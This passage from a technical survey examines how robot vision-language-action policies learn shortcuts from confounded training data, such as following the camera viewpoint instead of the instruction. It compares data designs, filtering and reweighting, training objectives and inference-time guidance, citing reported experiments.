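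Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Xing and colleagues ran ten trials per condition when they tested a real robot arm on a banana and a watermelon. If an arm takes the shortcut in 9 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true shortcut rate runs from 60% to 98%.

The results also depend on what counts as pursuing a goal. Guo and colleagues score the choice of object or action separately from its physical execution. On tasks involving colour, size and shape, with the objects' positions swapped, the model ACoT-VLA scored 76% for its choices and 53% for execution. Counting only completed tasks would therefore underestimate how often it chose correctly. Contact with an object is a looser standard, and a robot can touch both objects in one trial. In LIBERO-CF's background-object suite, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the familiar one in 37.1%, which totals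 more than 100% because some trials counted for both.

The "neither" column may need dividing further. Chen and colleagues observed π0.5 in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. It carried out the original task in 200 trials, roughly the requested task in 101, and a different task from its training in 59. In 5 it mixed parts of several tasks, and in 16 it did nothing coherent. A three-way score would count the 59 trials as "neither", but in many of them the instruction affected the choice of goal. When the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, π0.5 switched to some other trained task in 21 of 30 trials, which would not be expected of a policy that ignored language.

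An engineer should check the test before attributing a failure to the system. The released code for LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the changed one, so a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have seemed to ignore them. Chen and colleagues fixed this bug and wrote a script that performed the changed tasks using the objects' true positions. The script succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the suite where π0.5 scored 11%, which showed that the tasks were feasible.

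*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests instructions whose premises the scene contradicts. As a control, it pairs each conflicting task with a consistent one that has the same starting state. If the robot can't do the consistent version, its failure on the conflicting one is little evidence of which rule it learned.

### What these tests can miss

An engineer can test only the cues on the list. A policy that passes a test with swapped viewpoints may still rely on the tablecloth. With language models, a program can search for unsuspected cues by trying large numbers of prompts, but trials on a physical robot are too slow for this.

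Unusual combinations can also disturb a system for reasons unrelated to its goal rule. When Wang and colleagues used newly rendered scenes, one model's ability to read spatial relations from the image appeared to be 35%, compared with 84% on images from the training set. Gerigk and colleagues tested SmolVLA on a simulated task where the background colour indicated where to put a block. It succeeded in 98% of trials with the training pairings and 5% with the swapped ones, but in the swapped trials it never used the arm associated with the background. The new pairing may have disturbed its movements, or it may have blended the two tasks it had learned. A useful control is a new background associated with neither task. If the robot succeeds with that background and fails only when the background is associated with the other task, novelty alone isn't the cause.

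Many systems follow different rules for different instructions. In a two-way choice, where guessing would score 50%, GR00T-N1.6 was right 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position and 5% when it gave a colour, according to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The model had learned to move down whenever the instruction contained the word "red", wherever the red object was. It would have passed a test that used only positions, and its average score over both kinds of instruction would have been close to 50%.

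π0.5 was also inconsistent in the real-robot trials in *When Vision Overrides Language*. After 20 demonstrations with a Coke can and one with a Fanta can, it went for the Fanta in 9 of 10 trials when told to. After 20 demonstrations with the middle one of three identical cups and one with the left cup, it still went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one.

The learned rule can also change when an engineer retrains the same model on the same data. Gerigk and colleagues trained one version of SmolVLA three times with different random seeds. With swapped viewpoints, its average shortcut rate was 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across runs. The confidence intervals above cover only the variation between trials of a single trained system, so the engineer has to repeat the tests after each retraining.

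## Choosing training contexts that separate the possible rules

When a table of training contexts is missing some combinations, an engineer can record all of them, record a few that link the others together, add a handful of conflict cases, or reweight the existing episodes. These options differ a lot in how much work they take. Suppose a dataset has ten instructions, each paired with its own camera, and 20 demonstrations of each pairing.

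| Design | Pairings recorded | Demonstrations | Rules eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10 of 100 | 200 | None that go by the camera alone |
| Every instruction from one camera | 10 of 100 | 200 | Rules that go wrong from that camera |
| Every instruction from every camera | 100 of 100 | 2,000 | All rules in which the camera affects the goal |
| Original data plus one new instruction from every camera | 20 of 110 | 400 | Rules that ignore the instruction |
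| Original data plus one demonstration each of ten conflict cases | 20 of 100 | 210 | Rules that go wrong in those ten cases |
| Original data with new weights | 10 of 100 | 200 | None, because the data contain no conflict cases |

### Full crossing and cheaper versions of it

Full crossing leaves a single rule for the cues and values in the table, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added cue. Adding five tablecloths brings the total to 500 combinations, or 10,000 demonstrations at 20 per combination.

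Random assignment gives most of the benefit with fewer demonstrations. If the engineer keeps 20 demonstrations per instruction but picks the camera at random each time, a given cell stays empty with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the same 200 demonstrations fill about 88 cells. Most cells then contain only a few demonstrations, but the camera is a weak predictor of the task. Viewpoint is particularly easy to cross with instruction because several cameras can film the same demonstration.

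The engineer can also hold the incidental cue constant. In the two-cue example, filming both C and D from viewpoint A takes no more demonstrations than the original data. Four rules still fit, but all four are right from viewpoint A, so the policy should work as long as nobody moves the camera. Xing and colleagues say that the developers of π0.5 and of Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's robot model, deliberately fix some factors in their data while varying others.

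### When more variety helps, and when it hurts

If two laboratories have already recorded different tasks with different cameras, it may not be possible to get data for every task from every camera. In their LIBERO experiment with two ranges of camera angles, Xing and colleagues also tested whether more variety within each batch of data still helps. In all ten tasks, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl started in a different place, which the instruction described. The test swapped which camera range went with which starting positions.

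The experiments used three models: Diffusion Policy, which gets images but no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0. All three relied less on the shortcut when the ranges of camera angles were wider, and also when the ranges were closer together. More bowl positions per batch helped MiniVLA and π0, which received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. Reliance on the shortcut fell before the models learned to complete the swapped tasks, so the success rate alone would not have shown the early progress.

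These results show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers chose camera settings near the point where each model's behaviour changed. Widening two ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety within the ranges from the effect of distance between them. The scene also contained only one bowl, so a policy could have succeeded by looking for it regardless of the instruction. This makes the experiment partly a test of whether the models had memorized positions.

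In Xing and colleagues' experiment, mixing the two batches' bowl positions together on the table reduced shortcuts, compared with keeping them in separate areas. This result is in tension with their advice to allow somewhat larger differences between batches in the factors that matter for the task, which they give on the grounds that networks learn widely separated features first. Perhaps mixed positions let a network reuse movements from one batch in the other.

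More variety can also make things worse. MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero when the training data went from two viewpoints to one per task, even though the test positions and viewpoints stayed the same. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, the viewpoint leaves log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the task, written H(l|v). With one viewpoint per task, H(l|v) is zero because the viewpoint identifies the task. Counting viewpoints would make the second dataset seem more diverse, but calculating H(l|v) would have revealed the problem before training.

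### Linking data

In the real-robot study, Xing and colleagues recorded two batches of 20 demonstrations, each with a different camera and target object. They then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. In another version, they recorded nothing new and used an image generator to redraw every frame from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
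|---|---|---|
| Two original batches | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

People scored videos of the trials, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for an attempt at the instructed task, even a failed one. So with the third object, the robot went for the right object every time and failed only in execution. The success rates suggest 20 trials per model, ten for each swapped pairing. If so, their 95% confidence intervals are 8–42% for the original data, 53–89% with the third object and 34–74% with synthetic viewpoints. The third object clearly helped, but it's unclear from these trials whether it helped more than the synthetic viewpoints. The study also didn't compare it with an equal number of extra demonstrations that left the two cameras unlinked, so some of the gain could come from having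 more data.

It is odd that this worked, because the original objects were as confounded as before. The robot still never saw D from viewpoint A or C from viewpoint B. If E is the third object's instruction, there are now six combinations of instruction and viewpoint, four of them recorded. Each of the two unrecorded combinations could be assigned any of three goals, so nine rules fit the data, up from four. One of them is "do E when told E, and otherwise go by the viewpoint".

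The viewpoint alone no longer fits the training data. If all four recorded pairings are equally common, each viewpoint comes with two instructions and H(l|v) rises from 0 to 1 bit. The network has to use the instruction, at least to recognize E, and it sees one object from two angles with the same instruction. Whether it then learns to always use the instruction depends on its bias. Every training pair supports a shared rule, as in the earlier experiment with 49 input and output formats, and π0 had already seen many instructions in pretraining. A network trained from scratch might well learn the exception for E and keep the shortcut.

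Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which linking does determine the missing cells. They study classifiers for images with several attributes, such as a bird's type and its background, and assume that each attribute makes its own additive contribution to the log-probability of an image, apart from a normalizing constant. If a model has this form and matches the true distribution on the combinations in the training data, it also matches it on certain combinations that the data lack. The missing ones have to be weighted sums of the recorded ones, with weights that add up to 1. For the robot, the sum would be

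(A, D) = (A, E) − (B, E) + (B, D)

Suppose a score is 5 for E from viewpoint A, 3 for E from viewpoint B, and 4 for D from viewpoint B. Viewpoint A adds 2 points more than B, so D from viewpoint A must score 6. Without the scores for E, we couldn't work out that difference. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't extend beyond these combinations.

With two cues, a chain of recorded pairings must connect every instruction to every camera. Ten instructions and ten cameras can be connected with 19 of the 100 possible pairings, so the original dataset would need nine more.

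But additivity alone isn't enough for a policy that picks the goal with the highest score. Suppose viewpoint A adds 1 to the score for C, viewpoint B adds 1 to the score for D, and instruction E adds 5 to the score for E. These scores are additive and give the right goal in all four recorded pairings, yet the policy follows the viewpoint whenever the instruction isn't E. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the model has reproduced the exact probabilities, whereas training a policy on clear-cut choices mostly determines which score is highest. Linking data will therefore probably help, but a swap test is still needed.

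### Synthetic combinations

The synthetic viewpoints filled both empty cells, so in principle they should have eliminated every rule but the intended one. The shortcut didn't quite disappear, possibly because generated images can look slightly different from real ones. Real images from A always came with C and generated images from A always came with D, while the pairing was reversed for B. A network that can spot generated images could therefore work out the task from the image alone, and would then follow the viewpoint when tested on real images. Nobody has checked whether π0 did this. Passing the real images through the same generator would be a sensible precaution.

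Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes by cutting them out of one image and pasting them into another. In a test with a banana and a watermelon, where camera, tablecloth and object varied together in training, this lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. They haven't tried either kind of editing on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, where it could require a lot of computation and the image artefacts could be serious.

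### Searching for rare conflict cases

Adding a few conflict cases takes little work, but they may barely affect training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many are needed to make a difference in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent uses keys to open chests, and because training mazes usually have few keys and many chests, collecting every key looks like a good goal. The researchers varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the stand-in goal call for different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%.

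When training levels were drawn at random, agents pursued the stand-in until the share of levels separating it from the intended goal reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a version of the coin game, so a safe percentage for one task doesn't seem to carry over to another.

The proposed remedy is minimax regret training. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. While the agent learns, an adversary looks for levels where its regret is high and trains it on those:

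minimize over policies [maximize over level distributions (expected regret)]

Suppose 1% of levels separate the two goals and an agent that pursues the stand-in loses 1 point on each. Under random sampling its average loss is 0.01, which is easy to overlook. An adversary that plays only those levels raises the average to 1. It works better for the adversary to seek high regret than low reward, because it could get low reward by choosing mazes that no agent can solve, where regret is zero.

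Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε in deployment, provided that the policy can observe the level and the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. This holds because some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the optimum has at most ε regret on any mixture of levels.

Real adversaries are weaker than the one in the theorem. One tested method stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another also edits those levels to make new ones. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of levels separated the goals, a share at which random sampling had failed. When the editing method was given the true best return, it worked at every share above zero in all three games. When it estimated the best return from the highest score so far, it did worse than random sampling in the game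 with keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there. The adversary therefore missed those levels, which were the ones that separated the goals.

If the share of separating levels is exactly zero, the adversary has to create them. The standard edits couldn't do this, but when the adversary had edits that could, the method sometimes prevented the wrong goal. The engineer doesn't have to know the stand-in goal in advance. But the reward must still be correct in the unusual levels, which is a strong assumption when designers have never looked at them. A robot that learns from demonstrations has no such reward, so someone would have to demonstrate the right behaviour in each level the search found.

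### Reweighting and filtering

Reweighting requires no new recordings, but it can only amplify conflict cases that are already in the data. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are conflict cases, giving each of them a weight of 99 makes the two groups equal in total weight. With two tasks that are equally common in each group, this raises H(l|v) from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. However, 100 episodes now carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 396 episodes by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an episode's weight. The 100 conflict cases are also as easy to memorize as before, and any wrong labels among them count 99 times too.

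This requires knowing which episodes are the conflict cases. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's success. They run the trained policy and record whether each run succeeds. For each action in those runs, they use gradients to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more or less likely. A demonstration's score rises when it encouraged actions in successful runs and falls when it encouraged actions in failed ones. They then remove the demonstrations with the lowest total scores and retrain.

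In their bookshelf task, a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. When tested on the white background, which went with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and the upper book fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, but after the researchers filtered out half the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. A competing method, which trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, apparently treated the stacked book as a sign of failure because it was present in the failed runs.

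The program needed no information about the background, but the engineers had to run the robot in conditions where the background misled it. They knew to do this because they had created the correlation. If every test run had resembled the usual training pairings, there would have been few failures to learn from. The reported trials used only the white background, so they don't show how the filtered policy behaved on the other one. Filtering can also discard useful data. On one simulated task in the same paper, removing almost any demonstration lowered performance.

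### Choosing goals for existing recordings

When the goal is given as an image, an engineer can often change which image is paired with each recording without changing the recorded actions. Developers commonly take the goal image from the same recording that the policy learns to imitate, so the image shares scenery with what the policy sees. To avoid this overlap when training Minecraft agents, *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) pairs each recording with an image of the same kind of target in a different game world, plus a mask that marks the target. It draws a new goal image each time a recording is used in training.

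Attacca succeeded in 68–96% of episodes across four goal images with different backgrounds. ROCKET-2, an earlier agent fine-tuned on the same recordings with goals from the same world, succeeded in 8–28%. A further test, with 100 episodes per entry, suggests what ROCKET-2 had learned.

| Goal image | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, taken close to the target | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, taken far from the target | 24% | 89% |
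| Different world | 30% | 81% |

When the goal picture was taken from far away, ROCKET-2 could walk up to the target, then back off until its view matched the picture. This is a case of goal aliasing. The goal pictures in training showed the target from close up, so "make the view look like this" and "reach the marked object" required the same behaviour.

The new pairings may not account for all of the improvement. Seo and Yoon also train the network to mark the target in its current view and to recognize whether the agent is searching, approaching or interacting. When they stopped feeding these two predictions into the agent's actions, the agent still completed 50%, 12% and 18% of three long tasks, against 8%, 6% and 4% for ROCKET-2. The remaining advantage probably comes from the goal pairings and the practice in marking targets. Drawing from other worlds also can't remove a correlation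 that holds in every world. For example, dark stone still predicts diamond ore if the ore always lies in dark stone.

Goals can also carry too little information about which action to take. Hindsight relabelling turns any recording into a training example by treating a state the robot later reached as if it had been the goal. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows that the later the chosen state, the less it can reveal about the current action. Suppose a robot puts away three cubes, starting with each of them equally often. A picture taken just after it puts away the first cube gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about which cube to pick up first. A picture of the finished job gives none, because all six orders end in the same state.

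This affects nearby goals as well as distant ones. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at various distances and tested them with nearby goals supplied by a perfect planner. Behaviour-cloned policies trained on distant goals did much worse at reaching the nearby ones. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected, probably because the reward also carries information about the goal. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much small changes in the goal altered the action, compared with small changes in the current state. Policies trained on distant goals responded less to the goal at every distance.

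Replacing 25–75% of the goals with unrelated states had a similar effect, which suggests that the cause is the missing information rather than distance itself. Low information in the data doesn't necessarily make a policy ignore its goal, but these policies did move in that direction. Engineers who relabel goals should therefore include many nearby ones. A more complex fix raised success on a three-cube benchmark from 4% to 30% by training the long-range policy to respond to changes in the current state much as a short-range policy does.

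### Cues that nobody listed

Most of these designs start from a list of cues, but no one can list everything in a camera image. Medical researchers handle the same problem in controlled experiments by randomizing. If a coin toss decides which instruction the system gets after the scene is ready, the instruction is independent of the wallpaper, the time of day and everything else already in place, whether or not anyone thought of it.

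With few scenes, some features will still match the instruction by accident. If a coin toss decides the instruction in each of ten scenes, an unrelated feature with two values has a 2/1,024 chance of matching it perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 5,000 such features, about ten would match. Recording both tasks in every scene avoids this, because nothing in the starting image can predict the task.

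*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with old recordings. At points where a robot could have gone another way, a vision-language model suggests other instructions that would make sense there, such as turning right at an orange table, each with a simple command such as "turn right". A separate policy, trained only on simple commands, supplies the movements. The same image then appears with several instructions and different actions, so no feature of the image, listed or not, is enough to determine the action. In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three environments, this roughly doubled the success rate.

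The method forces a policy to use the instruction, but not necessarily all of it. If the instruction contains the word "right", a policy can fit the new data by relying on that word, without locating the orange table. The generated movements are also short, and the data include no images of what the robot would have seen after taking the other route.

Randomizing the instruction doesn't prevent correlations that arise after the instruction is chosen. An operator who reads "pick up the cup" may move the arm to a convenient starting position, or clear away the other objects, before the recording begins. The starting image then predicts the task again. The engineer can detect this with the classifier test on first frames described earlier, which doesn't require a list of cues.

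## Changing the objective or the input when the data cannot be changed

An engineer who can't record new episodes can still change the loss the network minimizes, the order in which its parts learn, or the actions it outputs while the robot runs. Most of these robot methods compare what a policy would do given the scene alone with what it does when also given the instruction. With language models, the engineer can also change how the input marks who wrote each part.

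### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, changes the loss. It aims to maximize

log [π(a|v,l) / p(a|v)] = log p(l|a,v) − log p(l|v)

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. Suppose the instruction is equally likely to name a cup or a plate. If the arm heads for the cup only when told to, seeing it do so identifies the instruction, and the right side is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If the arm moves the same way whatever the instruction, the right side is zero.

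The implementation relies on the fact that the underlying vision-language model reads its input in order, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens, called action queries, and pass only their internal states to the part of the network that generates movements. Training then has three components:

1. In the scene-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can't draw on the instruction, so the movement generator learns to predict actions from the image alone. This loss doesn't update the vision-language model, which might otherwise learn the shortcut.
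2. In the branch with language, the order is image, instruction, queries, and the movement generator learns to predict the same actions from both.
3. The ratio term uses the scene-only branch again. It is the log-probability of the instruction given the image and the queries, minus its log-probability given the image alone.

The total loss is 0.7 times the action loss with language, plus 0.3 times the scene-only action loss, minus 0.1 times the ratio term. Only the branch with language runs on the robot.

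On SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of trials, against 55.2% for the same base model with ordinary training. Adding the queries alone raised the success rate to 57.5%, adding the scene-only branch raised it to 61.3%, and adding the ratio term raised it to 66.5%. The baseline's four success rates are all multiples of 1/24, so they probably come from 24 trials per task, which would give its average a 95% confidence interval of about 45–65%. On a real robot that had to pick one of four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71.

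The instruction and the scene don't conflict in SimplerEnv, so a higher score there could come from better movement. The results on RoboCasa, where LangForce averaged 52.6% and the baseline 47.8%, suggest that some of the improvement does come from better movement. The table groups the 24 RoboCasa tasks by how much the instruction helped the baseline.

| RoboCasa tasks | Images only | Baseline with instructions | LangForce |
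|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object from a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Putting an object away and closing the door or drawer | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Moving an object from a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Moving an object from a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Moving an object from a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

LangForce gained 5 to 8 points in the first two rows of the table, where the image-only model already beat the baseline, and almost nothing in the last two. This pattern suggests that LangForce does not work mainly by making the policy use the instruction, because then the largest gains should be near the bottom of the table. The evidence is tentative, since each figure comes from only 200 to 300 trials.

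### Penalizing what the weights store

An older method limits how much a network can memorize. Yin and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a remedy for memorization in meta-learning, and call it meta-regularization:

loss = prediction error + β × KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

The method treats each penalized weight as a random number with a learned mean and variance. The penalty grows as the distribution of these weights, q(θ), moves away from a fixed distribution, r(θ), that carries no information about the tasks. A weight can therefore store precise information only if doing so reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty. The penalty covers only the weights that don't adapt to the task's examples, so it doesn't limit how much the network uses those examples.

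On the character-recognition benchmark with fixed labels, this raised accuracy on new characters from 7.8% to 83.3%. The strength β needs tuning, because a weak penalty still allows memorization and a strong one keeps the network from storing what it needs to do any task. Ordinary weight decay on all weights helped much less on the pose problem, because it also restrains the part of the network that processes the examples.

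The penalty grows with the amount of information a shortcut requires the network to store, so it suits a network that memorizes the poses of 50 objects. It would do little to push a robot toward following the instruction if the robot's shortcut links two viewpoints to two tasks, because that takes only a couple of bits to store.

### Training movement before language

Xu and colleagues change the architecture instead. Their model, BayesVLA, splits the policy into two factors:

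π(a|v,l) ∝ πᵖ(a|v) × L(l|v,a)

The first factor, the prior, assigns probabilities to actions that make sense in the scene. The second, the likelihood, scores how well each action fits the instruction. Suppose the prior is 70% for grasping the cup and 30% for grasping the plate, and the instruction "take the plate" fits the two grasps with scores of 0.05 and 0.95. The products are 0.035 and 0.285, so the robot takes the plate 89% of the time. But if training on one-sided data has produced a prior that favours the cup by 99 to 1, the robot takes the plate only 16% of the time when given the same instruction.

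BayesVLA partly avoids this problem by taking its prior for grasping from AnyGrasp, a model pretrained to find workable grasps on any object, rather than from the robot's own demonstrations. A small network then chooses among AnyGrasp's candidates using features from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. The network multiplies the features of each image region by its similarity to the instruction, so regions that don't match have less influence. For movements after the grasp, Xu and colleagues train a generator without language on half the data, freeze it, and train new layers on the other half to bring in the instruction.

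On their pick-and-place benchmark, BayesVLA succeeded in 56% of trials with unseen objects and 60% with unseen containers, compared with 38% and 40% for π0.5. On LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene almost always reveals the task, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials when the instruction named a different object. π0.5 scored 1%, but that may be due to the faulty LIBERO-PRO code, since Chen and colleagues' corrected figure for π0.5 was 26% across the four suites.

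*APT*, from the same group, keeps the order of training but drops the freezing. In the first stage, ten layers of the action expert learn from images and movements while the vision-language model stays fixed. The second stage inserts ten more layers between them, adds the instruction to the input, and trains everything together. The improvement with unseen objects mentioned earlier, from 56% to 84%, is the difference between joint training without the first stage and with it.

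A common alternative is to stop the action expert's gradients from reaching the vision-language model, so that robot training can't damage what the model knows about language. In *APT*, this protection alone gave 58% with unseen objects, hardly better than ordinary joint training. Adding the first stage raised the score to 74%, so the order of training mattered more than the protection. On a real robot, the complete method succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. Comparisons with π0.5 deserve some caution, because it scored 38% with unseen objects in the first paper and 70% in the second on what appears to be the same simulated benchmark.

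Both papers argue that the second stage has to use language because a policy that uses it can reach a lower loss than a scene-only policy. This argument fails when the scene determines the instruction, because a scene-only policy can then already reach the lowest possible loss.

Freezing the first stage can still help if its features happen to leave out the incidental cue. In the robot data with two viewpoints, the instruction adds no information when the network has the viewpoint, but it adds a full bit when the frozen features leave the viewpoint out. This example contradicts an inequality stated by Xu and colleagues, under which compressing the scene can't increase the information the instruction adds. However, features trained to predict the action from the scene will tend to keep the viewpoint, because it predicts the action. AnyGrasp's proposals are safer in this respect, since AnyGrasp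 never learned which object goes with which viewpoint.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Counterfactual Action Guidance, which *When Vision Overrides Language* introduces, leaves the trained policy alone. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the familiar object is 6 cm to the left and the requested one is 6 cm to the right. The policy would move the arm 6 cm left without an instruction and 2 cm left with it, so the instruction shifts the movement only 4 cm to the right. Setting ω to 3 triples that shift to 12 cm and brings the arm to the requested object, while ω = 5 would overshoot it by 8 cm. If the instruction has no effect on the policy's movement, the shift is zero and changing ω makes no difference.

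The action without an instruction can come from the same model with its text removed, which needs no extra training, or from a second model trained on images alone. The table shows average results for the second-model version on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of alternative instructions in familiar scenes.

| Model | Instructed task, before | Instructed task, with guidance | Familiar task, before | Familiar task, with guidance |
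|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |

Guidance stopped the wrong task far more often than it produced the right one. For π0.5, the rate of performing the familiar task fell by about 25 percentage points, while success on the instructed task rose by only 8.5, so many trials that would have ended in the wrong task ended in neither. That may be an improvement if the wrong task is dangerous, but guidance doesn't teach the robot a skill it lacks. Using π0.5 for both actions was less effective, with 16.8% success on the instructed task, perhaps because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input.

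Image generators commonly use a similar technique, and their developers prepare for it by randomly dropping the text during training. Guidance with a π0.5 model trained this way succeeded in only 3.7% of trials on the suite where the instruction names an object from the background, compared with 24.4% for plain π0.5. Dropping the instruction gives the network extra practice at choosing the task from the scene.

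### What an objective can recover

Lian and colleagues say that their method recovers language-conditioned policies from biased data, but whether it can depends on how biased the data are. If the scene fully determines the instruction, p(l|v) is 1 for every pair in the data, so log p(l|v) is zero. Since log p(l|a,v) can't be positive, the log ratio, log p(l|a,v) − log p(l|v), can't exceed zero under the true distribution. More generally, its average is the conditional mutual information between the instruction and the action given the scene, which is at most H(l|v), the entropy of the instruction given the scene.

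A network's estimate of the ratio can still be positive. If it gives the right instruction a probability of 0.5 from the image alone and 0.9 from the image and queries together, the estimated ratio is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. This measures how badly the network predicted the instruction from the image and gives no evidence about which cue should set the goal.

The ratio term in LangForce is open to this objection even when the data are ambiguous. Its queries come before the instruction and depend only on the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. Lian and colleagues also block gradients through the second term, so training treats it as a constant. The updates are then the same as those from a loss that trains the model to predict the instruction from the image and the queries. They tested a similar loss without the queries, which reached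 only 56.9% on SimplerEnv, and warned that it could strengthen the visual shortcut.

It is therefore unclear why the ratio term helps. Predicting instructions may preserve the pretrained model's language ability. Lian and colleagues report that LangForce could still answer ordinary text questions after robot training, while the baseline produced gibberish. They also report that on LIBERO's Goal suite, their model was worse than the baseline at predicting the instruction from the image (9.47 against 8.51 nats per token), and take this as a sign that it had preserved the scene's ambiguity. But ambiguity among ten equally likely instructions would account for only 2.3 nats over the whole sentence, so both figures mostly show that the models had become very bad at predicting instructions.

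In perfectly paired data, viewpoint and instruction are interchangeable, so any method that makes the system follow the instruction instead of the viewpoint must rely on something outside the recordings. Gains can come from three sources: leftover variation in the data, knowledge from pretraining, and a preference that the engineer builds in.

The experiments most strongly support the role of pretrained knowledge. When Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with those of Qwen2.5-VL, whose image and text features are less closely aligned, success with unseen containers fell from 60% to 46%. When they kept CLIP but trained the post-grasp part in one stage, success fell to 48%, while results with familiar objects didn't change. In *APT*, skipping the large-scale pretraining on robot data sharply reduced success with unseen objects, although the two-stage method still generalized to some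 extent.

The variation left in the data probably matters too. BayesVLA did far better on the pick-and-place data, where each instruction has four candidate objects, than on LIBERO. But the pick-and-place set also has 10,000 demonstrations and the LIBERO suite only 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity.

The built-in preference is easiest to see in Counterfactual Action Guidance, because the engineer chooses which input to remove and sets ω by hand. The same formula would amplify the image's influence if the engineer removed the image instead of the instruction. It is reasonable to build in a preference for the instruction, since the engineer knows which input that is. But this doesn't ensure that the policy learns what the instruction's words mean, and a policy could obey the word "cheese" every time while still taking it to mean the top right corner.

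All four robot methods start from networks pretrained on images and text, so none of their experiments shows what an objective alone could do with confounded data.

### When the instruction has too much influence

Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction can also reward the wrong behaviour. A robot arm that always reaches for the left side of the table when the instruction contains "cup" reveals the instruction as clearly as one that looks for the cup. *APT* includes results consistent with this problem. The results table shows their averages over the four LIBERO suites.

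| Model | Same instruction, objects swapped | Instruction names a different object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, all parts trained together | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did worse than π0.5 when the objects changed places, and the paper suggests that it relied too much on language and too little on the image. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. The 1% in the last column is doubtful for the reason given above, and if 26% is closer to the truth, LangForce had no advantage there either. On SimplerEnv, tripling the weight of the ratio term lowered LangForce's success from 66.5% to 61.6%, almost the same as with no ratio term.

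Wang and colleagues' block-pushing model, which copied its answers from the instruction, is a purer case of over-reliance. In further experiments, models copied when the instruction named the relation they had to predict, such as "left". On another block-pushing dataset, whose instructions named only the objects, models did not copy until the researchers added a word for the direction. Making the information about the push less reliable didn't increase the copying, and even a model with perfect information about the push copied.

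Better inputs therefore wouldn't have fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues instead removed the instruction from the part that predicts what a push will do, and gave it only to the planner, which compares the predicted outcomes with the goal. They also trained the model directly to locate the blocks in the current image. Its predictions then gave the correct relation about 88% of the time, with or without the instruction. Planning succeeded in 29% of trials, up from 14%, though a simpler model that never received the instruction did equally well. These are small models of flat, artificial scenes. A robot policy needs the instruction somewhere, but its designers can keep it out of any component that reports what is on the table.

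### Choosing between these methods and new data

*When Vision Overrides Language* allows a direct comparison between guidance and new recordings. The researchers trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of a dominant task in each scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. They then tested it on four of the alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
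|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

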